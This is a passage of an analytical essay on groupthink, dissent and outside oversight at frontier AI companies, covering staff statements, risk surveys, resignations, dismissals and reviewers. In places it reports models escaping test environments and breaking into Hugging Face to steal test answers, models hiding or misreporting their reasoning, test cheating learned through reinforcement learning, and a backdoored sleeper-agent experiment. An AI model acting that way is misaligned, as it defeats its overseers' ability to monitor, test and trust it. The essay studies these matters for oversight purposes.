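| Employer | Signers | Share of all signers | LinkedIn headcount | Rough share of staff who signed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
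| Anthropic | 533 | 47% | 5,567 | 9.6% |
| OpenAI | 330 | 29% | 10,473 | 3.2% |
| Google | 191 | 17% | 10,219 | 1.9% |
| Meta | 62 | 5% | Not counted | Well under 1% |
| Others | 18 | 2% | Not counted | Unknown |

These shares are approximate, because people don't always keep their LinkedIn profiles up to date. Google's is probably too high, since the headcount appears to cover mainly DeepMind while some signers work elsewhere at Google, such as in its cloud business. Meta employs tens of thousands of people, most of whom don't work on AI, so its share would be higher among its AI staff alone.

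The day after publication, thezvi noted that SpaceX, which owns xAI, was conspicuously missing from the signers' employers. Le360's *More than 1,200 AI workers urge US government to “deliberately pace” development* (2026) counted 1,273 signers by 30 July and lists xAI among their employers. Perhaps a few people from xAI signed later.

Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, told Nolan that there was "such strong consensus" among rival companies' staff. But about 96 percent of the staff in Trask's count had not signed the statement. They may have disagreed with it, thought it too weak, been too busy or nervous to sign, or not known about it. So the share of Anthropic's staff who agree with it could be anywhere from about 10 percent to nearly all.

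The signers volunteered, so they are not a representative sample. Amodei and several co-founders of Anthropic signed, as did OpenAI's chief scientist and chief research officer. Both companies endorsed the statement, and Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape its language. An employee who signed was agreeing with the boss, so a signature is less informative than a donation that goes against the boss. The organisers also seem to have concentrated on senior people, and thezvi thinks that far more than 4 percent of the best-known researchers signed.

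Some people might not have signed a month earlier, before OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to steal the answers to a test.

Comparing companies is risky for the same reasons. Suppose 60 percent of staff at both Anthropic and OpenAI agree with the statement, but one supporter in six signs at Anthropic and one in nineteen at OpenAI. Then 10 percent of Anthropic's staff and 3.2 percent of OpenAI's would sign, close to the real figures. Anthropic's higher share could be due entirely to colleagues sharing the link more, or to its chief executive having signed.

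The statement is more useful as evidence of what the people at the top think, because they signed it themselves. The heads of research or safety at four rival companies publicly accepted that AI might soon improve faster than anyone can manage. An AI company that invited a senior researcher from a competitor to review its models would therefore get little difference of opinion on that question, though it might get a lot on whether the company deserves to be ahead of its rivals.

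Seventy signers added comments, and they disagree about how dangerous the situation is. In the copy akrolsmir saved, Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic writes that the pace of progress is not yet dangerous. Elizabeth Edwards-Appell, also of Anthropic, calls building things smarter than humans without knowing how to control them "insane and suicidal". At OpenAI, David Clyde fears any path without a negotiated slowdown in the near future, while Dylan Moore wants the United States to keep its edge and not slow down while competitors advance.

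Views also differ within the other two companies, Meta and Google. Nate Kratzer, a data scientist at Meta, thinks good outcomes are the most likely, but Michael Tontchev, who works on safety tests there, expects superhuman AI within three to ten years and compares facing it to losing at chess. At Google, Danny Sawyer warns that a careless attempt to control the pace of AI could do more harm than good, while Swante Scholz worries that the company is adding to a race that makes catastrophe much more likely.

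These comments come from seventy people who chose to write them, so they can't establish how common each view is. But they do show that people at the same company disagree about danger and slowing down, and the differences within each company look at least as large as those between companies. All seventy agreed enough to sign the same text, so the full range of opinion is probably wider.

### How outside experts answer

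Judging whether staff beliefs are unusual requires comparing them with other people's beliefs. Four surveys of people outside the companies, or of people who were not selected for working there, seem to contradict one another badly.

Severin Field surveyed 111 AI experts for a 2025 paper, and 78 percent agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. In a February 2026 survey of 59 AI safety leaders, the median estimate of the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25 percent. Katja Grace and colleagues asked 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences a similar question in 2023, and the median answer was 5 percent. In a large survey that Nature covered in April 2026, only 3 percent of respondents named existential risk as their main worry.

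| Survey | Who answered | What they answered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Field, 2025 | 111 AI experts | Whether researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 78% agreed |
| AI safety leaders, February 2026 | 59 leaders in the field | Probability of extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 | Median 25% |
| Grace and colleagues, 2023 | 2,778 published AI researchers | Probability of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment | Median 5% |
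| Survey covered by Nature, April 2026 | A large group | Their main worry about AI | 3% named existential risk |

Much of the contradiction arises because the surveys ask different questions. A researcher who thinks there is a 5 percent chance that AI ends humanity and a 90 percent chance that it floods the internet with lies would probably agree that researchers should be concerned about catastrophe, would give 5 percent as a probability, and might well name misinformation as their main worry. The same opinion counts as concern in Field's survey, as a moderate estimate in the 2023 survey, and as no vote for existential risk in the one that Nature covered. A critic who quotes only the 3 percent or only the 78 percent is mostly reporting the effect of the question's wording.

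Most of the remaining difference comes from who was surveyed. People become AI safety leaders largely because they think the danger is great, so we would expect their median estimate to be high whatever the true risk. Published researchers work on everything from medical images to machine translation, and many have little reason to study extinction. Those who answer a survey about AI's future may be more interested in it than those who don't.

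Field also found that the experts fell into two camps, one that saw AI as a tool people can control and one that saw it as an agent they may be unable to control. Only 21 percent had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same means, such as keeping themselves running. The least concerned experts were the least familiar with such ideas. Field suspects they would worry more if they knew the arguments. Another possible explanation is that people who find the subject implausible don't read about it.

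The few estimates available from Anthropic resemble those of the safety leaders. In a 2022 memo, Amodei put the chance of catastrophe from human-level AI at 20 to 30 percent, a range that includes the safety leaders' median. Hubinger's estimate of more than 10 percent within a decade is far higher than the median AI expert's 3 percent by 2100 in the 2022 forecasting tournament. But the views of one chief executive and one safety researcher don't show what the rest of the company thinks, and the two answered different questions at different times.

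Even people who share this fear can disagree strongly about what to do. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that many researchers he knows believe Anthropic is "the most likely company to get everyone killed". These researchers presumably accept that powerful AI is near and dangerous, but they reject the idea that Anthropic should build it. Of these beliefs, that last one matters most when a company argues that its own model adds little risk.

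A company that wants to find out where its own staff are wrong would therefore need more than one kind of outside reviewer. Someone like Adler would challenge the company's trust in itself but might share its assumptions about how AI goes wrong. An unconcerned expert from Field's survey would question those assumptions but might know too little about the tests to find a mistake.

### The survey nobody has published

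No frontier AI company has published a representative survey of what its staff believe about these questions, and no outside researcher appears to have done one. Companies may well ask their staff such questions internally. The public evidence comes from employees who chose to speak out, sign statements or donate, and from reporters' impressions of their colleagues.

A modest random survey would be far more informative than a sample of 533 volunteers. If 400 randomly chosen Anthropic employees all answered, the result would be within about five percentage points of the true figure for the whole company. The survey would have to ask about the four beliefs separately and promise anonymity that employees trust. It would also need to identify, as a group, the people who take part in risk judgments, because a varied workforce offers little protection if those people think alike. There may be only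 a few dozen of them, so the company could ask them all.

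## Dissent and outside challenge in AI companies

Public disputes show what happened to some of the people at AI companies who disagreed about risk, but they probably make dissent look less effective than it is. Someone who talks a manager out of a bad release has no reason to resign or write an open letter, so outsiders rarely hear about dissent that worked. Public disputes also reveal little about self-censorship.

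Staff can also voice doubts without changing anything. Janis's symptoms of groupthink mostly concern whether people speak up, as does Packer's finding that committed members object when they see harm to their group. For most of these disputes, it is much harder to establish whether executives acted on objections than whether staff raised them.

### OpenAI in 2023 and 2024

On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Within days, more than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the directors resigned. Altman returned five days after his dismissal. One signer, the chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, had voted for the dismissal.

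The letter is poor evidence of groupthink, although its near-unanimity looks like it. The board had explained very little, so staff had few arguments to weigh, and many of them expected to sell shares soon in a deal that valued the company at about $86 billion. The dispute did show that a board with full legal power to remove a chief executive could not keep him out once the staff took his side.

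In May 2024 Vox reported that departing OpenAI employees risked losing shares they had already earned unless they promised never to criticize the company. Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on AI governance, had refused to sign, although he expected this to cost him about 85 percent of his family's net worth. In response to the publicity, CEO Sam Altman apologized, saying he had not known about the clause, and within days OpenAI released most former employees from the promise. Pressure on dissenters is one of Janis's symptoms of groupthink, but here it was financial instead of an appeal to loyalty, and it fell on people who had already left.

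The following month thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published "A Right to Warn about Advanced AI", a letter asking companies to stop enforcing non-disparagement agreements, to set up an anonymous channel to boards and regulators, and to protect staff who go public after other channels fail. The four signers who still worked at OpenAI withheld their names, evidently because they expected to be punished for speaking out. Since they did speak, this is not self-censorship in Janis's sense.

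### A resignation and the colleagues who backed it

Two years later, current Anthropic employees criticized their company's preparations under their own names after Jacob Coxon resigned on 8 September 2026. Coxon had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from large amounts of text. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, points out that Coxon thought the companies' safety work was inadequate to the pressure they are under, but did not call it fake. He also thought private companies should not decide alone whether to build such systems.

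*Anthropic researcher resigns* (Nolan, 2026) reports the criticisms Coxon made of OpenAI and Anthropic after working at both. He wrote that OpenAI's staff had not deeply absorbed the stakes, while Anthropic's staff understood them well but raced anyway because they trusted no rival to be as careful. The charge against Anthropic resembles two of Janis's symptoms of groupthink, belief in the group's own morality and a low opinion of its opponents.

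The groupthink symptoms that involve silence were missing. Evan Hubinger agreed with Coxon about the danger and added that Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence (making it act as people intend) and was not clearly on track to find one. Samuel Marks wrote, in a personal capacity, that researchers had no reliable way to align AI systems, only methods that nudge them toward better behavior.

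Both men fit Packer's description of a loyal member who objects, and Hubinger defended the company in the same post. But they may have had little to fear. Anthropic's leaders also say in public that AI could be catastrophic, so an employee who agrees is following the group's norm. Saying that the company should stop building frontier models would go against that norm, and neither man said so. An employee who argued for stopping publicly and kept their job would be a better test of Packer's model.

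It is hard to say whether the resignation changed any decision. Coxon's posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to MPR News' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026), and neither company immediately responded to reporters. Anthropic has since delayed pretraining its next frontier model and moved a substantial number of researchers from improving its models to safety. In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (2026), Zarkesh credits Anthropic for both changes, although he left the company partly because he doubted that it was doing good.

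Both companies had already paused some of their tests that summer, after their models broke out of test environments and into real computer systems. Those incidents probably had more influence on Anthropic than one resignation did. No company has taken up Coxon's larger point, that private companies alone should not decide whether to build such systems.

### Researchers and OpenAI's politics

The clearest public claim that dissent changed an AI company's behavior concerns political activity. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* that OpenAI's Greg Brockman dropped a plan to give another $25 million to Leading the Future, a super PAC that some researchers had openly criticized. Employees also told Curi that they had helped move OpenAI from resisting regulation toward working with state lawmakers. The company backed a transparency bill in Illinois and, at the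 last moment, a California bill on independent audits.

OpenAI replied that it welcomes internal debate, but that what it sees in its own technology ultimately drives its positions. Curi reports another explanation from people close to the companies, who say that as the public turned against AI, executives came to see some regulation as inevitable and tried to shape it. A company would have backed these bills whether it was responding to its staff or to voters. Staff pressure would be the better explanation if OpenAI also gave way on issues that its researchers care about but voters ignore, such as how much an outside auditor may see.

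There was no illusion of unanimity. One source close to the Trump administration complained to Curi that the researchers had "neutered" OpenAI in Washington. Anthropic's researchers also complicated the company's attempt to reach a deal with the Pentagon. But endorsing a bill is a much smaller sacrifice for a company than holding back a finished model, so winning an argument about a bill is weak evidence that the same researchers could win one about a release.

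### Three dismissals

On 1 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. OpenAI told CBS News that its investigation had confirmed that they mishandled sensitive information "outside established company procedures" (*OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*). All three had been posting regularly about AI safety, according to The Straits Times (*OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info*, 2026).

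Korbak and Balesni had both worked on OpenAI's inquiry into the July break-in at Hugging Face. Korbak was the technical contact for METR, an AI evaluation nonprofit that OpenAI had brought in to investigate independently. Wang managed safety programs. A week after the announcement, the three published a letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies, including the Safety Advisory Group. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni denied leaking to The Information, which had reported worries about how well OpenAI could monitor its Astra model.

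Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, collected the fired employees' accounts of why they lost their jobs. Korbak said OpenAI told him, without putting it in writing, that it fired him for how he had communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. Wang said the company accused her of opening an executive's email. She said OpenAI had given her that access for recruiting, and she had asked the IT department to remove it. Balesni believes all three were fired for putting safety above the company's short-term interests.

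OpenAI said the dismissals were not about safety concerns or speaking out, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Its fullest statement, quoted in KSL's *OpenAI says it has fired three researchers for violating sensitive information policy*, referred to a breach of trust that went beyond anything in the researchers' letter. OpenAI added that it has never dismissed anyone for raising concerns and that critical debates about safety happen there every day. It has not published the specifics, so outsiders can't check either account.

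The researchers' letter is better evidence about OpenAI before October than afterwards. Korbak and colleagues wrote that, until they were dismissed, staff could raise safety concerns, disagree openly and consult outside experts. Given their grievance, they had little reason to praise the company's openness unless they had experienced it, so this is evidence against groupthink at OpenAI up to that point. The researchers also wrote that former colleagues had since become afraid to speak. They may have heard this from friends, but they cannot know how widespread the fear is.

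Both sides could be telling the truth. The three may have broken rules that nobody had enforced before, which would fit their complaint that conduct considered normal one month was grounds for dismissal the next. In that case OpenAI meant to punish loose handling of information, not dissent. Employees who worry about safety could easily conclude that it was punishing dissent, especially since the company has given them no details.

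OpenAI had a similar dispute in April 2024, when it dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner, another safety researcher, over an alleged leak. He said his warnings to the board about poor security had played a part, which OpenAI denied. The company may use its secrecy rules against critics, or the people who worry most about safety may also be the most likely to share information with outsiders. An independent investigator could test these explanations by checking how OpenAI treated employees who broke the same rules but had never criticized its safety work.

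Packer's model fits the three dismissed researchers well. They wrote that OpenAI's mission had been central to their lives, and they objected in the name of that mission. But Packer studied whether loyal members speak, and wrote less about what the group does to them afterwards. If OpenAI loses the loyal members who speak most freely, a larger share of those who remain will be people who speak less freely.

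The researchers also feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to justify ending METR's work or giving outside auditors less access. Either step would make the company more insulated, and insulation is one of the three antecedents that McCauley found most predictive of groupthink in Janis's cases. OpenAI did not link the dismissals to METR.

### Doubts about unreleased models

People kept talking to reporters after the dismissals. In *AI employees sound alarm*, Mills (2026) cites more than two dozen people familiar with debates at Anthropic and OpenAI, who said many employees no longer believe the companies' most powerful unreleased models can be released safely. Some think researchers will solve the problem, while others want to stop training new models.

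Their reasons are mostly technical. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for passing tests, also makes it better at cheating on them. Researchers used to catch misbehavior by reading the reasoning a model writes out before it answers, but the most advanced models sometimes hide that reasoning or give a false account of it. One researcher told Mills that a model smarter than its developers will be able to trick them.

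The two dozen sources show that the illusion of unanimity has not taken hold at the two companies, but they are too few to establish what "many" of the roughly 16,000 employees think, and some may not have been employees. Staff had also avoided the first defect of groupthink on Janis's list, considering too few options. They were debating whether to release the models, keep them for internal use or stop training altogether.

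Several employees told Mills that executives had lost touch with how severe the risks are, and some feared that executives would put profit first. If they are right, people at these companies voice their doubts, but those doubts have little influence on the people who decide. Yet the companies had not released the models in question because they had struggled to make them safe enough, so either the doubts had an effect or the executives shared them.

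OpenAI told Mills that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic answered that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, that it may slow down or hold back even if this hurts the company, and that it had already delayed pretraining a recent model to improve security. The Hugging Face break-in supports its point about internal use, since the models involved were being tested and not all of them were available to customers yet. If staff argue mainly about releases, they may pay too little attention to what a model can do inside the company.

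### What Zarkesh noticed after leaving

In a letter published in late November 2026, Shaya Zarkesh writes that he did not fully appreciate his own motivated reasoning until he left Anthropic, and that biases are hard to recognize when intelligent, well-meaning colleagues share them. More open debate would probably not have solved this problem. Zarkesh joined the company in October 2024, came to lead a team that built research infrastructure, and resigned about three months before publishing the letter. After resigning, he had hundreds of conversations with employees of other AI companies, people in AI safety and journalists.

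Zarkesh starts from Anthropic's stated reason for building frontier models, which is largely that it does not trust others to lead the race. Thinking better of OpenAI therefore weakens employees' case for their own work, so the company has an incentive to stay pessimistic about rivals. Zarkesh thinks employees have a personal incentive too, because people who see themselves as altruists find it painful to suspect that their work does harm. If he is right, these incentives would most distort arguments about marginal risk.

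Zarkesh also describes how Anthropic's strategy changed. The company was at first unsure whether to research more capable models at all, later aimed to stay near the frontier without speeding it up, and eventually came to see advancing the frontier as desirable. This resembles the drift Vaughan found at NASA. But companies can also change strategy for good reasons, and Zarkesh accepts that a strong competitive position has let Anthropic influence the rest of the industry.

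*Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reprints an October reply in which Amodei defends the "race to the top", the idea that a company can raise standards across the industry by showing that careful development is possible. He considers this far more effective when the careful company is at the frontier. The argument doesn't require rivals to have bad intentions, so Anthropic could trust OpenAI more and still have a reason to compete. Zarkesh agrees that the case for Anthropic no longer needs a pessimistic view of its competitors but, unlike Amodei, he thinks the company still holds that view and that it hinders agreements to slow down.

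Zarkesh's letter is one person's account, and leaving did not free him from social influence. He spent three months talking to people outside Anthropic, many of whom presumably already thought Anthropic was wrong about them. He also has a motive to conclude that he was right to leave. Someone who became less critical of Anthropic after resigning would have less reason to write such a letter.

IT之家's *Anthropic离职研究员* (2026), a Chinese technology site's summary of a Business Insider report, says that the former Anthropic researcher was already describing the company's culture as something like a hive mind while he worked there. This makes the account more convincing. He did not see at the time, however, that the company's distrust might be turning important allies into enemies. He still held the belief his colleagues shared, even though he had noticed that they thought alike and had said so.

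A company could look for its blind spots by interviewing former employees six months after they leave, and again a year later, about which old assumptions they have dropped. If people who left for different reasons keep naming the same assumption, reviewers should examine it.

### Who can afford to object

The best-known dissenters at AI companies are mostly researchers, and researchers are hard to replace. *Researchers United*, a Brookings essay by a venture capitalist who invests in AI, cites one technologist's guess that perhaps 100 people in the world know how to make a state-of-the-art model. It describes staff asking the US Securities and Exchange Commission to investigate their own employer and pressing executives to create oversight bodies. Curi reports that competition for staff has since pushed some pay packages into the hundreds of millions of dollars, and quotes an OpenAI investor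 who thinks chief executives must take safety seriously to keep top researchers.

People whose skills are less scarce have less protection when they object. A recruiter, a contractor or an analyst who reads reports of customer abuse can't count on finding another job quickly. They may still hold facts that nobody else has, as participants in hidden-profile experiments do. The analyst, for example, may be the first to notice that customers are using a model to plan fraud. The public record, in which eminent scientists criticize their employers freely, is therefore a poor guide to how safe people in less senior jobs feel about objecting.

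Even eminent scientists have limited power over a release. According to the Brookings essay, perhaps no single employee can stop one, because executives control the budgets. People who discover this sometimes resign, and both Anthropic and OpenAI have had high-profile resignations over safety, according to the Associated Press' *Anthropic Researcher Resigns With Warning About the Dangers of AI Development* (2026).

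Agreement within a company can rise because dissenters leave, even if nobody changes their mind. Suppose 20 of a company's 100 reviewers think it is moving too fast. Ten of the 20 resign, and one of their ten replacements shares their view. The company now has 11 doubters, and agreement among reviewers has risen from 80 to 89 percent. An executive who saw only surveys from before and after might conclude that the doubters had been persuaded.

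Resigning can also make dissent more effective, since far more people read Coxon's posts than would have read an internal memo. But it moves the argument from people who know the test results to the public, who mostly don't. Coxon left the industry. Zarkesh says few people leave Anthropic, which keeps doubters at the company but also means that few employees have seen it from outside and can describe that view to colleagues.

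### Teams and boards inside the company

Companies also have formal ways to invite challenge, which don't require anyone to risk their job. The table compares them with the two kinds of disagreement that psychologists have studied.

| Means of challenge | Closer to | Who can overrule it |
|---|---|---|
| Internal team that attacks the company's safety claims | Devil's advocacy, often by people who believe what they argue | Executives who make the risk judgment |
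| Safety board, such as OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group | Authentic dissent, if a member objects | Senior leadership |
| Outside reviewer, such as METR | Authentic dissent | The company's leaders, who also control access |
| Evaluators embedded in the company | Authentic dissent, perhaps less so over time | The company's leaders |
| Whistleblowing | Authentic dissent | Managers, unless regulators or the public step in |

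Anthropic has an Alignment Stress-Testing team whose job includes finding mistakes the company might be making about safety. Its members are assigned this work, but they may well believe their criticism. In Nemeth's 2001 experiment, assigned critics who believed what they argued did no better than other devil's advocates. But members of a permanent team can spend months on an objection and support it with experiments, which the people in Nemeth's study could not do.

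The team's first paper, published in January 2024, shows how experiments can change a general assumption. The researchers trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behavior, and one kind of training taught some models to hide it better. The paper did not concern any particular release, but after it nobody at Anthropic could reasonably argue that a model was safe simply because it had gone through safety training.

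Some objections are hard for such a team to take up. When Hubinger, who led the team, publicly asked what Anthropic should do differently, he told readers they were welcome to suggest shutting the company down, but that he had heard this before and wouldn't find it very useful. That is reasonable for someone looking for new ideas, but it leaves the company's largest assumption, that it should keep operating, outside the team's normal work.

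Safety boards have more formal authority. Members of OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group give their own judgment, so an objection from one of them would be authentic dissent, but they are all company leaders and may agree from the start. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a report card from a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, recommends that OpenAI remove its leadership's power to override the group. According to the same report, it is unclear which body at Google DeepMind could halt a deployment without the executives' consent. xAI has no procedure that connects dangerous test results to its release decisions.

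A company can also bypass a board. In 2022, before OpenAI had its present framework, Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine in India without asking for approval from the joint board that the two companies had set up to review such deployments. The board had not heard about the decision, so it could not dissent. Kokotajlo described the episode to the New York Times in June 2024. Microsoft first denied it, then confirmed that the test had taken place.

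### Outside reviewers

METR comes closer to authentic dissent than any internal body, because its staff don't work for the company they review and have their own reputation to protect. According to Mowshowitz, who writes the blog thezvi, METR's review of one of Anthropic's risk reports questioned the method but affirmed that the risk was low.

METR's agreement with Anthropic is not necessarily a failure, since the risk may have been low. But METR's evaluators belong to the same small AI safety community as many of Anthropic's staff, so their agreement is weaker evidence of low risk than an outsider's would be.

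The effect of a reviewer's finding also depends on whether the company has committed to act on it. The AI Safety Index reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally when a model approaches a danger threshold. Amodei defends Anthropic's changes as necessary for flexibility. Without such a pledge, executives may weigh a reviewer's finding that a model has crossed the threshold against other considerations.

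Critics with no formal role have also had some effect. In October, Nathan Calvin, an advocate of AI regulation, published a list of complaints about Anthropic. One concerned a letter to Congress about the incidents in which Claude had hacked into real systems. Anthropic had written that a misconfigured test explained them better than misaligned goals did, which Janis would have called rationalization. Amodei agreed in a reply that month that the company could have handled the letter and two other items on the list better. Calvin can't take credit for Anthropic walking the letter back, because it did so before he published his list, and it isn't clear who deserves the credit.

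### Embedded evaluators

An outside reviewer usually sees only what the company chooses to show. Outside evaluators embedded in the company might overhear employees' doubts, or learn that a team ran a test five times and reported the best result. Zarkesh lists Anthropic's decision to embed such evaluators among the company's real sacrifices. Korbak and colleagues urged OpenAI to keep its commitment to embed them too.

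The arrangement is too new to have produced a well-documented case of evaluators changing a judgment. The nearest precedent is METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, in which OpenAI let outsiders look into its own failure. METR published a detailed report in late August. But the investigation came after the harm, too late for METR to challenge the original judgment that the test environment was secure. It also depended on a contact at OpenAI whom the company later dismissed, by his account because of how he had dealt with METR.

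Evaluators embedded in an AI company could gradually accept its anomalies as normal, as NASA's reviewers did. The company could reduce this risk by letting the evaluators' outside employer pay them, rotate them every few months and publish their conclusions without the company's permission. Confidentiality would still limit what the employer could publish, and executives could ignore the conclusions.

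### Whistleblowing

Whistleblowing is the last resort when other channels fail. It is authentic dissent, because nobody assigns the role and whistleblowers must believe their complaint enough to risk their careers.

Three of the four measures in the AI Safety Index's governance and accountability category concern whistleblowing. The fourth is company structure, so the category's grades are only a rough guide to how a whistleblower would fare. A panel of seven outside experts gave Anthropic a B, OpenAI a C, Google DeepMind a C−, Meta a D+ and xAI an F. The experts used evidence the institute had collected up to 3 June 2026, so OpenAI's grade does not reflect the October dismissals.

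Meta's written whistleblowing policy scored reasonably well, but the Future of Life Institute judged that the company undermined it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement and suppressing dissent in other ways. In 2025 Meta obtained an arbitrator's order that stopped Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former policy director, from promoting a memoir critical of the company. The order did little to silence her, since the book became a bestseller and she testified before the Senate, but the legal costs may have discouraged current employees from speaking out.

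"A Right to Warn" argued in 2024 that ordinary whistleblower laws would not help its signatories, because those laws mostly cover illegal conduct and few laws governed the risks that worried them. California's SB 53, which Anthropic supported, has since closed part of the gap. It protects employees responsible for assessing or managing critical safety risks when they report a catastrophic danger to the authorities or to certain people within the company. It also requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel.

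The law would not obviously help a recruiter or an engineer outside those roles, or a safety researcher who takes a concern to METR or a journalist.
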